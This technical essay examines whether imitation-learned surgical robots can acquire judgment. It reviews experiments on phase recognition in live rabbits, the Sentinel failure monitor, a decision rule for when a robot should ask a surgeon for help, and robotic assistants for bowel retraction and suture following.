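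Such a network could act as a gate that blocks the clip applier until the critical view passes. The robot would then get its movements from demonstrations and one piece of judgment from labeled images. This suits the bounded-task view, since engineers can test the gate separately. It would also help with misperception if the labels came from several surgeons who examined the image without the pressure of the operation. But the gate covers only a decision that surgeons have already learned to define, so it can't help with a problem nobody thought to label.

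Surgeons' spoken reasons could convey more of their judgment than their movements alone. A surgeon might say "I can't see behind this tube yet" while continuing to dissect, which would distinguish that reason from others for the same movement. Sullivan and colleagues' findings suggest that an interviewer should go through the video with the surgeon afterward and ask about each choice. This would take much longer than recording the operation, and nobody knows how much of the missing judgment it would recover.

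### Knowing which step comes next

Deciding when one step is finished and the next should begin is among the simplest judgments in an operation, but an experiment on live rabbits shows that it can be hard for a robot that has learned the movements. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix, on four rabbits. They trained a diffusion policy on these recordings and ran it on four other rabbits, with two robot arms and an electric cutting instrument.

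The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, moving the instruments from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching them. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy could act, and people finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

During these runs the surgeon pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the policy was in: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutter, or cutting. Yee and colleagues had trained a network to identify the phase from the endoscope images, but its labels matched the surgeon's on only 24.6 percent of steps, about the same as the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

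The demonstrations did contain this judgment, since the team had labeled the phases in every recording and corrected the labels by hand. Yee and colleagues blame the failure on the change of endoscope between the demonstrations and the robot's runs. An earlier test on a rabbit cadaver had failed similarly. The network jumped to the final phase within a median of 10.6 seconds, and it couldn't correct itself because the team had designed it never to return to an earlier phase.

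Errors in identifying the phase greatly reduced the policy's success in a simulator. The policy lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue in 81 percent of 16 runs when it received the true phase, but in only 25 percent when a network trained on the demonstration videos supplied the phase. Training that network on simulated images instead raised the success rate to only 38 percent. The policy could make the movements in all three cases, but it often made them at the wrong time.

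The surgeon also supplied judgment before the policy took over, by placing the instruments and checking that their positions were within the range seen in the demonstrations. The team allowed the cutting current only when five conditions all held, including closed jaws and an interlock controlled by a person. The three successful operations are evidence that demonstrations can transfer the movements of an appendectomy to a living animal, but they leave open whether the robot could decide when to cut.

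### Noticing failure and asking for help

A robot without a surgeon's judgment could still be useful if it could detect situations it can't handle. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks for two signs of failure.

One sign is inconsistency. A policy makes overlapping predictions if the robot executes only part of each action chunk. If it predicts 16 steps and executes eight, the last eight steps of one prediction cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. A policy that is coping well should roughly agree with itself about those moments. Since the policy is partly random, Sentinel draws many samples from each prediction and compares the two distributions. It adds up the differences over the run:

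$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\left(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\right).$$

Here $D$ measures how much an earlier prediction, $\bar\pi_{ik}$, differs from a later one for the same moments, $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$. The robot executes $k$ steps per prediction and has made $j$ of these comparisons by step $t$. Sentinel raises an alarm when $\eta_t$ exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

The other sign is lack of progress. A robot can stall or drift away from its task even when its actions are consistent with one another. To catch this, a vision-language model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress.

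In simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, the consistency check caught 44 percent of failures, and the two checks together caught 93 percent. On a real robot that had to push a chair into place, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Agia used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that took 14 seconds on average to reply, so a current model would probably be faster and more accurate.

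Ten failures are a small sample, since a monitor that catches only 74 percent of failures would still catch ten in a row about one time in 20. The false alarm is roughly what the method should produce, because the team set the threshold from just ten successful runs. Even if the team had used the highest score from those runs, an eleventh successful run would have up to a one in 11 chance of exceeding it.

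False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a surgical robot fails in 5 percent of operations, and its monitor catches every failure but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of successful operations. Only about a third of the alarms would be real $(0.05/(0.05+0.095) \approx 0.34)$. A surgeon who has answered many false alarms may respond less carefully to the next one.

Agia notes that Sentinel also detects failures as they happen and doesn't try to predict them. That is soon enough when a robot is moving a chair, or when a clip applier has missed its tube in open space, but it is too late to prevent a bad cut.

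The misperception that Way and colleagues described would be especially hard to catch. A robot that mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct would still approach it steadily and so pass the consistency check. It would also appear to make good progress as it placed one clip after another. The vision-language model could flag the error only if it identified the anatomy more accurately than the policy did, and the missing judgment would then come from that model, not the policy.

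A robot could instead ask for help before it acts, whenever its doubts are large enough to justify the interruption. If $p$ is the probability that it has the wrong tube, $L$ is the harm of clipping the wrong tube and $c$ is the cost of interrupting the surgeon, it should ask when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a mistake would do 10,000 times as much harm as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 99.99 percent sure. To follow this rule, the robot must estimate very small probabilities accurately. To show with 95 percent confidence that it errs in fewer than one in 10,000 cases where it doesn't ask, evaluators would need about 30,000 such cases without an error. Until they have that evidence, it makes sense for the surgeon to confirm the tube every time.

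### Robots that work under a surgeon

People still make most of the decisions in robotic surgery in 2026. In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for how much of an operation a robot controls. At Level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements, and at Level 1 it assists while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At Level 2 it performs a task that the surgeon has chosen and started. Judgment starts to move to the robot at Level 3, where it proposes plans for the surgeon to approve. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions under supervision, and a Level 5 robot needs no human.

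Pescio and colleagues report that most commercial systems are still at Level 0. Even new kinds of hardware can be at that level. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs in which humanoid robots held the instruments, but a senior surgeon performed both operations from a console. The workflow included confirming the critical view. The rabbit experiment fits Level 2 because the surgeon started each phase.

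Pescio and colleagues consider camera control and tissue exposure natural tasks to automate first, since this relieves the surgeon of routine work without replacing surgical judgment. Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, built a robot assistant for tissue exposure. The surgeon points an instrument at a section of bowel, and the robot grasps the bowel there. It holds still until the surgeon grasps the other end, then pulls the bowel straight and keeps it taut.

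The robot has to judge which of five phases the operation is in. One part of the network estimates the probability $\pi_h$ of each phase $h$, and a separate part for each phase proposes a movement $\mu_h$. The robot carries out the weighted average

$$\hat a = \sum_{h=1}^{5} \pi_h\, \mu_h.$$

If the network assigns a 70 percent probability to holding still and 30 percent to pulling, the robot pulls at 30 percent of its usual speed. This is a reasonable compromise when a slow pull does no harm, but for some decisions, such as whether to cut, no average of the options is safe.

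The robot was trained on 120 demonstrations with artificial bowel and succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 for ACT without the phase estimates. Two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, never completed the task. $\pi_{0.5}$ often started to pull before it had a firm grasp or before the surgeon was ready. Mazza and colleagues attribute both models' failure to the small amount of data.

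The new policy also succeeded in 13 of 20 trials under changed conditions, including dim light and unfamiliar places to grasp, and in 12 of 15 trials on real pig bowel, which it had not been trained on. In two of the three failures on pig bowel, it grasped two loops at once and pulled them. The team has also shown successful runs in live pigs but hasn't yet reported a success rate for them.

Phase recognition worked much better here than in the rabbits, probably in part because the surgeon's instrument marks most of the transitions. When the surgeon points it at the bowel, the robot should grasp, and when the surgeon takes hold of the other end with it, the robot should pull. Recognizing the surgeon's decisions is a narrower skill than judgment, and 120 demonstrations were apparently enough to learn much of it.

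Suture following divides the work the same way. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, a low-cost arm learned from 160 demonstrations to take the loose thread after each stitch and pull it tight. Four policies succeeded in 50 to 75 percent of trials in which a person held the thread still and gave no help. Most failures came from misjudging depth.

The best policy, $\pi_0$, then worked with a surgeon sewing on a silicone pad and handled 23 of 25 stitches, although this test isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimeters toward the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants, so some near misses became successes. The result measures how well the surgeon and robot worked together, which is arguably what matters in an operating room.

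The two failures interrupted two of the five rounds of stitching, because the surgeon had to put down an instrument to correct the robot. If the robot succeeds on 92 percent of stitches and its errors are independent, it would finish a 20-stitch closure without interruption only 19 percent of the time. An assistant like this isn't ready for routine use, but its mistakes delay the surgery rather than injure the patient, so some are acceptable while engineers improve it.

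These results support the bounded-task view as a description of current practice. They don't show that judgment must always stay with the surgeon, because neither assistant had a chance to learn it.

Simulated operating rooms could provide that chance. In the talk that Health Data Management reported, Unberath described using a digital copy of a room to prepare a humanoid robot to clear away bottles and other objects after a procedure. Unberath also showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder removal on a live pig.

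A surgical simulator could present thousands of patients in whom the right action is to stop, and a wrong cut would harm nobody. This would provide the rewards and repeated mistakes that the practice view depends on. However, the simulated patients would have to include the right variants, and the tissue would have to look real enough that a robot that hesitates in the simulator also hesitates in surgery. The surgeons who design the test would also have to decide what counts as a good decision in each case, so part of the judgment would still come from them.

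An experiment on pig gallbladders could show whether demonstrations can pass on judgment. Surgeons would operate on undissected specimens, including some with abnormal anatomy, and could keep dissecting, clip, or stop and ask for a colleague. Engineers would train one policy on recordings of these operations and another on the same recordings plus the surgeons' reasons, given in interviews. They would then test both policies on kinds of anatomy absent from the training data, with a panel of surgeons deciding when clipping was safe.

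The engineers would adjust both policies to stop equally often in safe cases, because otherwise a policy could avoid clipping the wrong tube just by always stopping. If the first policy stopped in most of the unsafe cases, recorded decisions would be enough to transfer some judgment. If only the second did, the robot would need the reasons as well. If neither did, the surgeon or a separately tested check would still have to decide whether to clip.
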